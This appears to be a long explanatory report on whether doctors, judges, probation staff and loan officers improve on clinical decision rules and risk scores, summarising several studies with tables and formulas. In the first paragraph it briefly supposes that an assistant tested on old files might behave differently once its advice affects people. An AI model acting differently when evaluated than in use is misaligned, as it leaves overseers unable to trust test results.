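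The residents had to fill in a form covering every checklist item before deciding, so they may have been more systematic than usual. They also knew that every patient would get an X-ray whatever they answered. Sanders and colleagues contrast this with a randomised trial in France, where emergency physicians who made the decision themselves X-rayed 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% under the Ottawa rules. Doctors may say an X-ray is unnecessary when a mistake will be caught, but still order one when it won't. An assistant tested on old files, where its advice affects nobody, could similarly behave differently in use.

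Emergency medicine researchers often don't compare decision aids with doctors' own judgement. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017) reports a survey in which Schriger, Elder and Cooper reviewed 2,060 articles in one leading journal and found 171 on decision aids. They could find a comparison with unaided physician judgement for only 21 of the 171. The aid did better than physicians in two of those comparisons. According to ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018), it did clearly worse in six and about the same in the rest. The two aids that did better were the Canadian C-Spine Rule for neck injuries and a neural network for chest pain that was too unwieldy for widespread use. ACEP Now adds that some of the even results may be due to weak study designs.

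Doctors probably do better in these studies than in the older reviews partly because they could see and examine the patient, which gave them more information than the rule had. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two of four areas. In many, researchers worked out the score afterwards and may have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors recorded their findings on a structured form, which may have made them more accurate than in ordinary practice. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that either doctors or scores are better at diagnosis.

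### Judgement added to a rule

Four studies in the review by Sanders and colleagues come closer to testing overrides, because the doctors or paramedics knew the rule's result and could depart from it. In the table, "caught" is the share of people with the condition whom each method identified, and "cleared" is the share of all patients whom it classified as not having the condition.

| Suspected condition and rule | Patients (number with the condition) | Rule alone | Judgement with the rule's result |
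|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung, Geneva score | 277 (71) | Caught 72%, cleared 55% | Caught 89%, cleared 53% |
| Appendicitis, Fenyo score | 830 (256) | Caught 90%, cleared 66% | Caught 100%, cleared 63% |
| Clot in the leg, Oudega rule | 1,002 (136) | Caught 95%, cleared 50% | Caught 98%, cleared 21% |
| Neck injury, Canadian C-Spine Rule | 1,974 (12) | Caught 100%, cleared 43% | Caught 100%, cleared 38% |

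Judgement helped in the lung study, where doctors found about 12 clots that the score alone would have missed and cleared almost as many patients. The surgeons who assessed patients for appendicitis appeared to do even better, finding about 25 more cases. But their decisions determined who had an operation, and pathologists could examine only the appendixes that were removed. If a surgeon chose not to operate and the patient's mild appendicitis settled, the study might have counted that decision as correct.

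In the leg study, the doctors found about four more clots than the rule did, a difference that could be due to chance, and sent roughly 285 more people without clots for further tests. By the break-even test, the extra referrals were worthwhile only if missing a clot is at least 70 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Some of the extra referrals resulted from the study's threshold, which counted a patient as cleared only if the doctor put the risk below 10%. The paramedics who checked for neck injuries kept about 100 more people under precautions than the rule required and found no additional injuries, but the study had only 12 injured patients, so it had little chance of showing a benefit.

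Randomised trials could provide stronger evidence. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 trials of diagnostic rules, covering 14 conditions. Most had a high or uncertain risk of bias, and the main outcome was usually a management decision. These trials compare care with a rule to care without one, so they measure what the rule adds to a doctor's judgment. To measure what overrides add, a trial would have to require one group of doctors to follow the rule and allow another to depart from it.

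### Patients with the same bleeding score

Without such a trial, researchers can still check whether doctors' decisions contain information that a score lacks. Alur and colleagues did this for 3,617 people who came to three hospitals in an American academic health system with bleeding in the upper or lower gut between 2014 and 2018. An adverse outcome meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning for admission within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The researchers treated each emergency physician's decision to admit as a prediction of an adverse outcome, and compared these decisions with several cut-offs on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score.

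| Policy | Admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The American guideline's cut-off, which admits patients who score above 1, was right more often than the physicians. But the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of who decides better. The most accurate policy was to admit only patients who score above 7, which no hospital would choose because it would send home more than a quarter of those who went on to have an adverse outcome. Out of 1,000 patients, the guideline's cut-off would avoid about 50 unnecessary admissions compared with the physicians, but send home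 about four more people who needed care. The figure of four is very rough because it depends on rounded percentages.

A doctor can make more mistakes than a score and still add information. Suppose that 1,000 patients have the same low score and 40 of them will need treatment. Following the score would mean sending everyone home, which is the right decision for 96% of them. A doctor instead admits 300 patients, including 30 of the 40 who will need treatment, and is right for only 72%. But 10% of the patients she admits need treatment, compared with 1.4% of those she sends home. Her decisions separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones within a group that all had the same 4% risk according to the score.

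Her admissions would be good overrides at a decision threshold of 5%, but not at 15%.

Alur and colleagues looked for this pattern in three ways. First, they compared patients who matched on all nine inputs to the score, and found that the physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes on average. But most of the 669 matched groups contained only a handful of patients, so they couldn't tell which kinds of patient benefited from a physician's assessment. Next, they grouped patients by total score. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below the guideline's cut-off. However, patients with the same total can have different inputs, so a better formula might have told them apart without a doctor.

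Their third method is a compromise between these two. It starts with a class of rules that a hospital could realistically use, and forms groups in which none of those rules can tell patients apart. Call a patient's inputs X and the outcome Y. A group is "α-indistinguishable" if, for every rule f in the class:

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If α is close to zero, no rule in the class gives noticeably higher predictions to the members of the group who will have the outcome. The investigators chose decision trees that ask at most three yes-or-no questions about the nine inputs and the score. This produced only seven groups, each large enough to study separately. They formed the groups using 2,893 patients and tested the physicians' decisions on the other 724, where the decisions still appeared to predict outcomes.

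The paper also proves how much such information is worth. Within one of these groups, the rules can do little better than predict the group's outcome rate for everyone, which gives an average squared error equal to the variance of Y. Now let D be the physician's decision, 1 for admission and 0 for discharge, and fit a straight line that predicts Y from D. The line reduces the squared error by:

Cov(Y, D)² / Var(D)

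The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(Y, D)². The paper's guarantee is this amount minus 2α, because the rules may retain a little predictive power within the group. If a physician's decisions are unrelated to the outcome, they get a weight of zero, so in principle using them does no harm.

In practice, using the physicians' decisions lowered the squared error among the 724 patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the difference was not statistically significant. Squared error may be a poor way to detect useful judgement. In the invented example, the physician separates patients with a 10% risk from patients with a 1.4% risk, but the squared error falls by only about 4% because most patients have no adverse outcome whatever she does.

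Alur and colleagues then used the seven groups to build decision rules. For each group, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies. One policy automatically admits the group with a predicted risk of at least 90% and leaves all other decisions to physicians. It would automate 7.6% of decisions. It would not have changed any decision in these data, since the physicians had admitted all those patients, but it would protect such patients from an occasional lapse by a physician.

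Another policy consults physicians only about the group in which their judgement added most, and automates the other 86% of decisions. It would cut admissions among patients without an adverse outcome from 77% to 53.6%, but it would also admit only 97.4% of patients with one, compared with 99.7% for the physicians. For every 1,000 patients, that is about 136 fewer unnecessary admissions and 10 more people wrongly sent home. The investigators warn that this miss rate may be unacceptable, because guidelines expect such rules to catch at least 99% of patients who need care. They also chose the attractive policies by their results on the same 724 patients, so the policies would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

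The physicians' apparent insight may also partly result from their own decisions. An admitted patient may have a procedure that nobody would have performed if he had gone home and the bleeding had stopped by itself, and the study would then count his admission as a correct prediction. Alur and colleagues think this problem is much reduced, because a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure and the data include readmissions. It probably isn't eliminated, since the specialist can't treat a patient who has gone home.

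The study also doesn't identify what the physicians noticed. They may have used the patient's appearance or history. They may also have used exact laboratory values, since the score puts a haemoglobin of 9.5 and one of 6.5 in the same category. A better formula could use the laboratory values, and an assistant could find the history if someone had written it down, but neither could use an impression that nobody recorded. An earlier test by some of the same researchers, which swaps the decisions made for similar patients, can also detect that experts know something extra but can't identify what it is.

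### Departures from a stroke guideline

Doctors' decisions can add information to a rule on average, even if most of their departures from it are mistakes. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) studied departures directly in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so guidelines recommend them according to the patient's risk.

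A doctor may depart from a guideline because she hasn't heard of it or because she disagrees with it in a particular case. To tell these apart, the investigators searched doctors' notes by computer for the first mention of the guideline. After that point, doctors followed it more often but still far from always, and the remaining departures could not be due to ignorance of the guideline.

Abaluck and colleagues then checked whether these departures reflected real differences in how much patients benefit from the drugs. Doctors choose whom to treat, so their patients' outcomes alone could not settle this. The team therefore applied machine learning to data from eight randomised trials to estimate the benefit for different kinds of patient. If doctors had good medical reasons for departing from the guideline, the patients they left untreated against its advice should have had less to gain from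 the drugs. For most departures, the measurable differences in benefit were too small to justify the decision. The team estimates that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes, a much larger gain than they would expect from making more doctors aware of the guideline.

The analysis can't credit a doctor for withholding the drug because of something the trials did not record, such as a patient's repeated falls at home. A patient may also have refused the drug. The 24% counts only strokes, while a full assessment would also count bleeding. These are reasons to investigate particular departures from the guideline, but they don't show that the departures were right. A doctor or an assistant who often departs from it should be able to name the facts behind those decisions, so that someone can test them.

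### Radiologists with AI predictions

An expert with useful private information can still fail to combine it with a prediction. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average.

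The investigators found that the radiologists made two errors when revising their estimates. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as statistically independent of what they already knew. The second error is the same double counting that occurs when a case detail repeats an input to a score. If the AI predicts a high risk because of a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, that prediction should not raise the radiologist's estimate again.

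Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first error but could worsen the second, because they would then count the shared evidence at its full weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, each case should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

Alur and colleagues' method for bleeding patients is another way to combine a physician's judgement with a score. The physician gives her own judgement, and a regression fitted to past outcomes sets its weight among patients whom the rules can't tell apart. She doesn't have to work out how much of her evidence the score already includes. But the hospital needs enough past cases in each group to estimate the weight. Alur and colleagues fitted the method on 2,893 patients and tested it on 724, and could not confirm an overall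 gain.

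## What happens when judges, probation officers and child-protection staff override risk scores?

Courts and probation services override many risk scores, so researchers can check whether the overrides were right. In most studies, overrides made predictions worse. But a small share of bail judges did better than their tool, and child-protection staff in one American county often resisted scores that were wrong because of a computer fault.

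### Comparing a judge with the tool

The most detailed evidence comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law required these judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or an arrest for a new crime. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on each risk. It recommended detention only for people with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

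The judges usually decided before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes. They relied on a short written report that listed the tool's inputs and some case details: the defendant's address and telephone number, race and gender, a description of the charges, and any concerns noted by a court officer. This put them in much the same position as an assistant that reads a case file and never meets the person.

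Simply comparing misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges. A judge who detains half of all defendants may have a low misconduct rate among the rest because she is strict, even if she is poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

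Both rates are shares of the people released. Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants and 17% of those commit misconduct. The tool would release the 84.5% with the lowest scores, and the researchers estimate that 13.8% of them would commit misconduct. The judge's overrides therefore raised the rate by 3.2 percentage points. For a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does but detains more of them, the difference is zero, because she has changed only the decision threshold.

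The 13.8% is hard to measure because some of the people whom the tool would release were in jail. The researchers estimated their missing outcomes from the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked in rotating shifts, and which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. The average risk of defendants should therefore have been about the same for every judge.

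If a judge releases every defendant with a low score, all their outcomes can be observed, so their misconduct rate is the rate for the whole low-scoring group. Because her defendants are similar to other judges' defendants, that rate also applies to the low-scoring defendants whom other judges detained.

If no judge releases every low-scoring defendant, a line through the judges' results can estimate the misconduct rate if all of them were released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 13% commit misconduct. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%. Angelova and colleagues fitted a line to the results of all 62 judges, many of whom released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data. They repeated this at a range of score cut-offs to find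 the tool's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. They then estimated how many judges were above or below the tool's rate, after allowing for chance variation in each judge's record.

Without the random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed that either none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

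### Nine judges in ten did worse

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Those shares appear in both their 2023 working paper and the published article, and the more detailed figures come from the working paper. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the judges' existing release rates, or about 15% of the usual rate.

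The working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released defendants at random. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, and the rate would have been the same for a random selection of defendants. Among the people the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those they released.

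That last inference is fragile. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and a small change in it greatly changes the estimate for the few people detained, whose true rate could be as high as 20%. The 69% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much firmer. In a version of the analysis that relied less on extending the line, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

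If the city had released everyone, the rate of misconduct per person released would have fallen. But total misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 incidents per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

Money bail may explain part of the judges' poor results. The study counts a defendant as detained if he stays in jail because he can't pay bail. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 may mean to release the defendant, but release then depends on the defendant's savings, which may have little to do with his risk. The judges who did worse than the tool set money bail more often than other judges, and did particularly badly when they set it.

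Some judges might also have had aims that the researchers did not measure, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for missed hearings, new crimes and violent crimes separately, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its estimated cost to society. With those weights, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. A judge who released people for humane reasons that applied across all these groups could still look unskilled, but the law in this city did not allow judges to consider such reasons.

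A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict who would do well. Only a background in police work did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

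### What the better judges noticed

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers put those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool in one group and the rest in another. The second group may include some judges who did slightly worse than the tool, so it is not the same as the 10% who did better. As a group, though, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, while the first group's was 3.5 points above it.

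The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and for people with similar recorded histories. For example, both were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. A low override rate therefore would not have identified the best judges here.

The better and worse judges differed in how they used information that the tool did not use. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's habits by using the tool's inputs to predict whom its judges would release. Following these predictions would have given both groups nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the tool's. The better judges did better than the predictions, so their departures from habit added something useful, while the worse judges did worse. When the researchers added case details from the written report to the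 model, it explained only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which the worse judges trailed the tool. The rest came from decisions that followed no pattern the model could detect.

Some of the systematic mistakes involved ordinary details. The worse judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a specific concern noted by a court officer, although both details predicted misconduct. All of these details appeared in the same report and would look equally relevant to a reader who didn't know the outcomes of past cases.

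NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) also examines how judges reacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case had little bearing on the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, however, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points. The drop occurred among the worse judges, whose release rate was down by about 12 points in the second shift after the case, according to a chart in the paper. The better judges' rate barely changed. Non-white defendants were 10 points less likely to be released after such a case, compared with less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released hardly changed, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement.

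Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about what they consider when deciding whether to require money bail. The better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug and alcohol problems, and the defendant's finances, while the worse judges gave more to demographics, mainly race. The sample is small and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately, but their decisions fit these answers. At the same risk score, the better judges were 9 percentage points more likely than the worse judges to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, 13 points more likely to order supervision, and 10 points less likely to require money bail.

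Part of the better judges' advantage may be that they used case details to decide how to release people, as well as whom to release. If a judge notices a drug problem and sends the defendant to treatment, the treatment may keep him out of trouble. The misconduct rate among defendants she releases would then fall even if she predicted risk no better than the tool. The tool can't reduce misconduct this way because it recommends only release, release with regular check-ins, or detention.

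Angelova and colleagues suggest building the details that skilled judges use into the tool, and giving judges regular feedback on the people they released. They also found that 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning tool that used the same inputs as the existing one. Some judges who could improve on a simple score would therefore be unable to improve on a better one.

### Overrides in prisons and probation

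Prison and probation services use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people and which programmes to offer them. Many of the tools sort people into categories such as low, medium and high risk, and let staff change the category. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk* (2025) covers 21 studies of such changes, involving eight tools for adult and young offenders. Among people whose category staff had changed, the original category had an AUC of 0.674 and the new one had an AUC of 0.593, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tools were only moderately good at ranking these people, and the overrides removed almost half of the tools' advantage over guessing.

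The AUC may fall among overridden cases because staff picked the wrong people to move. It can also fall because moving people upward puts many of them in the same top categories, even though their original scores differed. Suppose an officer moves one person from low to high risk and another from medium to high, and only the second reoffends. The original categories correctly ranked the second person as riskier, but the override puts both at the same level. That loss of ranking could lower the AUC even if both people were somewhat riskier than their scores indicated.

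Comparing outcomes for everyone assessed is a better test of whether staff chose the right people for overrides, because it includes those whose risk category they didn't change. If people whom staff moved from medium to high risk reoffend more than those who stayed at medium, the adjusted categories should generally predict reoffending better than the originals. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, compared the two sets of categories using records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff had overridden the tool in 15.4% of cases, and the adjusted categories generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

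Wormith, who co-wrote the study, received royalties from sales of a closely related tool, so he had a financial interest in the tool's reputation. But the result agrees with the larger review and with a much smaller study of the Static-99, which estimates the risk of another sexual offence. Clinicians in that study had rated 100 men who completed a treatment programme, and had adjusted their ratings in 30 cases. Over about four years, the adjusted ratings predicted less well than the clinicians' original scores. Careless scoring does not explain the difference, because researchers who rescored the same men got similar totals.

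Most people on probation, unlike detained defendants, are free to reoffend, so the outcome of an upward override can usually be checked. But closer supervision might change that outcome by preventing a crime, which would make a correct override look wrong. It might also detect a breach that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, making a mistaken override look right. Prevented crime could explain some of the adjusted categories' poor performance, but to explain the whole difference, extra supervision would have to prevent a lot of crime among the people moved upward.

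### Why most overrides are upward

In Ontario, overrides moved about 5,900 people to a higher risk category (94.1% of overrides) and fewer than 400 to a lower one. Bail judges' overrides were split much more evenly between the two directions.

| Setting | Cases or people | Overridden | Share of overrides that were upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, one American city | 37,855 | 18% | Just over half |
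| Prison and probation, Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94.1% |
| Short prison and community sentences, Quebec | 15,744 | 4.1% | 76.5% |

The Quebec figures come from *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023), which looked for combinations of facts that made an override more likely. According to MHS's summary of the results in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, people with a low score were ten times as likely as others to receive an upward override if they had committed a violent or sexual crime and had a hostile attitude, such as being intimidating or controlling.

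Frechette and Lussier think that staff used overrides more to get the supervision they wanted than to correct predictions. The tool predicts reoffending of any kind. An officer may accept that a man convicted of assault is unlikely to reoffend and still want to watch him closely, because a second assault would be much worse than a second theft. The officer has lowered the decision threshold for him. If the only way to get closer supervision is to change his category from low to high, the officer has to record him as likely to reoffend. Researchers will then count the override as a bad prediction, although the officer never predicted that he would reoffend.

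Concern about serious crime may explain why staff override risk scores, but it did not help them identify the right people in a study by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo that MHS describes. Staff overrode the score for 35% of sex offenders, compared with 15% of other offenders, and the overrides made the tool worse at predicting sexual, violent and general reoffending.

MHS, which publishes the tool used in Quebec, also describes a habit it calls double dipping. An officer sees a low score on the mental health section, thinks it understates the person's problems, and raises the overall category, so the same evidence counts twice. MHS recommends arranging help for the problem and leaving the risk category alone. According to the tool's manual, staff should override it in fewer than 10% of cases and record their reasons. MHS benefits if people trust its scores, but recording reasons is still useful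 because it would show whether the officer was disputing the risk or the threshold.

An officer might raise a low score because the law or an agency's policy requires close supervision after every sexual offence, rather than out of caution. This may account for some of the overrides for sex offenders, but it is unlikely to explain the general pattern, because the tools in Ontario and Quebec present the override as a matter of professional discretion. In Quebec, the group with the most upward overrides was distinguished partly by a hostile attitude, which takes discretion to judge. A reliable answer would require records that separate mandatory overrides from voluntary ones.

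Fear of blame is probably a larger influence. If an officer leaves a man in the low category and he kills someone, she may have to defend her decision at an inquiry. If she moves him to the high category for no good reason, he will have to report more often, and probably nobody will ask her why.

Bail judges have similar worries, especially when voters can remove them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow the tool's recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little throughout, so political pressure made judges less willing to override the tool downward without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

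### When only the recommendation changes

If fear of blame affects judges' decisions, a recommendation should matter even when it adds no new information about risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this using a change in Kentucky law. Court officers had been scoring defendants from 0 to 24 and could tell judges by telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same, and there was no new recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

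The new policy called for much more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the change judges had spared only 32% of all defendants from money bail. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants as a comparison group to account for other influences on bail decisions at the time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants spared money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

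Part of this increase may have come from the scores themselves, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by comparing people just below and just above the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes at that boundary but the recommendation does not, so any difference in how judges treat the two groups must come from the label. Judges had apparently already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

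As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that these people are low risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 points.

Albright explains the results with a model of a judge who worries about her reputation. She requires money bail when:

P(misconduct) × cost of being blamed > P(detention) × cost of detaining someone

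Here P(misconduct) is the chance of misconduct if the judge is lenient, and P(detention) is the chance that money bail will keep the person in jail. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and she gives detention a weight of 1 and being blamed for a lenient decision a weight of 4. She will require money bail from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 12.5%. If the state then recommends leniency, she can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong, so the weight she gives to blame falls to, say, 2. Her threshold rises to 25%, although no defendant's risk has changed.

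The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may instead have followed the legislature's wishes because they thought it was entitled to decide how much risk was acceptable. In either case, the recommendation changed the threshold but not the prediction. The study therefore can't show whether the judges' decisions improved, because that depends on what the threshold should be.

A judge may decide differently if an assistant recommends releasing a defendant than if it only reports that the defendant has a 15% risk, even if the recommendation follows directly from that risk. A recommendation to override a score could also let her blame the assistant if the decision turns out badly, and so make overrides more common without making them more accurate.

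### Where people did better than the tool

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool based on nine facts, in some cases but not in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, found that providing the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' later behaviour.

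The trial can also show whether the tool made the judge's decisions more accurate, even though some outcomes are missing. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit misconduct if released without cash bail. If fewer of those people were released without cash bail in one group, more of them must have been given cash bail. The researchers can therefore estimate how many more or fewer mistakes the judge made with the tool, without knowing which decisions were mistakes.

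In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that seeing a risk-assessment tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. They also found that following the recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge.

This result can be consistent with the finding that 90% of judges did worse than their tool, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they compared only how well the judge and the tool ranked defendants. The Dane County study used the recommendations that the tool actually gave. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for far too many of them. A judge who ignores many of those recommendations may be right, but the best remedy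 would be to change the cut-off for everyone. The places, tools and judges also differed, and a tool that beats most judges in one city may not beat them in another.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether the county should investigate phone reports that a child may be at risk. Since 2016, a statistical tool has helped them by using the family's public records to estimate the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high and others were too low.

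De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers paid attention to the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so a very high score for a family with little in its records could have seemed implausible.

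The study compared these workers' decisions with the tool's corrected estimates, not with what later happened to the children, so it doesn't show that they could improve on a correct score. When they rejected a miscalculated score, they were in effect correcting its inputs. People may be considerably better at noticing that a score doesn't fit the facts it is supposed to summarise than at judging how much a new fact should change the score.

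## Do loan officers and managers improve on scoring models?

Many lenders approve applicants whose credit score is above a cut-off and refuse those below it, unless a loan officer overrides the result. On most credit scores, a higher number means a safer borrower. Lenders therefore call refusing someone above the cut-off a high-side override, and approving someone below it a low-side override. In terms of risk, the first is an upward override and the second a downward one. Credit law limits the reasons an officer may use for either.

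Suppose a lender earns $8 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $72 on each loan that goes bad. It breaks even at a default risk of 8/(8 + 72), or 10%, so it uses that as its cut-off. If officers approve 200 applicants whose predicted risk is above the cut-off and only 14 of them (7%) default, the overrides earn the lender $480. This doesn't show that the cut-off is too strict, because the officers picked those 200 people and others with the same scores might do worse.

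If the officers instead refuse 200 applicants above the cut-off, the lender faces the problem of selective labels. A drop in defaults wouldn't show that the officers chose well, because refusing people at random would also reduce defaults.

### Letting lenders adjust the limit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, avoided much of this problem by studying how much lenders lend instead of whether they lend. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. A company called Credit2B gave them a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Its neural network used payment records, financial statements and other data. Many suppliers' internal rules restricted departures from the recommended limit.

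At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider for raising or lowering a customer's limit, with instructions to use it to reflect private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw no change. A customer whose limit fell could still buy on credit, so the researchers could usually see whether that customer paid.

Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommended limits but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in other suppliers'. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit agency, also rose by two to three points more.

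Almost all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than suppliers without it on public companies, or on private ones that used social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that human judgement helps mainly when there is very little public information about the borrower.

Suppliers with the slider did worse on customers who also bought on credit from many other suppliers. Late payment rose among these customers, and their Experian scores fell by 1.2 points relative to the other group. But orders also grew much faster for suppliers with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. For those suppliers, the increase in late payment would reflect a looser credit threshold rather than worse predictions.

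The experiment was short, and it measured late payment more than loss. The researchers did not register their subgroups in advance. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Some suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommended limit, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

### What officers learn from borrowers

Soft information is what a lender learns from dealing with a borrower, such as whether a relative has offered to help with repayments. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies its use at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model made all the company's lending decisions. Regulators had capped interest rates, which limited what the company could charge risky borrowers, and the model refused so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The company therefore hired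 loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer sees the model's recommendation, which draws on more than 20,000 variables, and then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

The study covers 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. When most approved applicants scored below the cut-off, the cut-off probably doesn't match the lender's aims, and the officers are partly making corrections that a new cut-off could make more consistently.

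Officers lent more than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer. Their decisions were more profitable than the model's terms in 52% of cases, but some large losses pulled their average contribution down to about −0.5% of the amount lent. That average is a weak test of the overrides. To estimate the model's profit, the researchers assumed borrowers would have repaid the same share of a loan made on the model's terms, even when the model had recommended no loan. The data also exclude everyone the officers refused.

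The officers' contribution to profit varied with the circumstances of the loan. The table shows this contribution in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | 7.7% | +0.9 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| Notes describe suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.5 |
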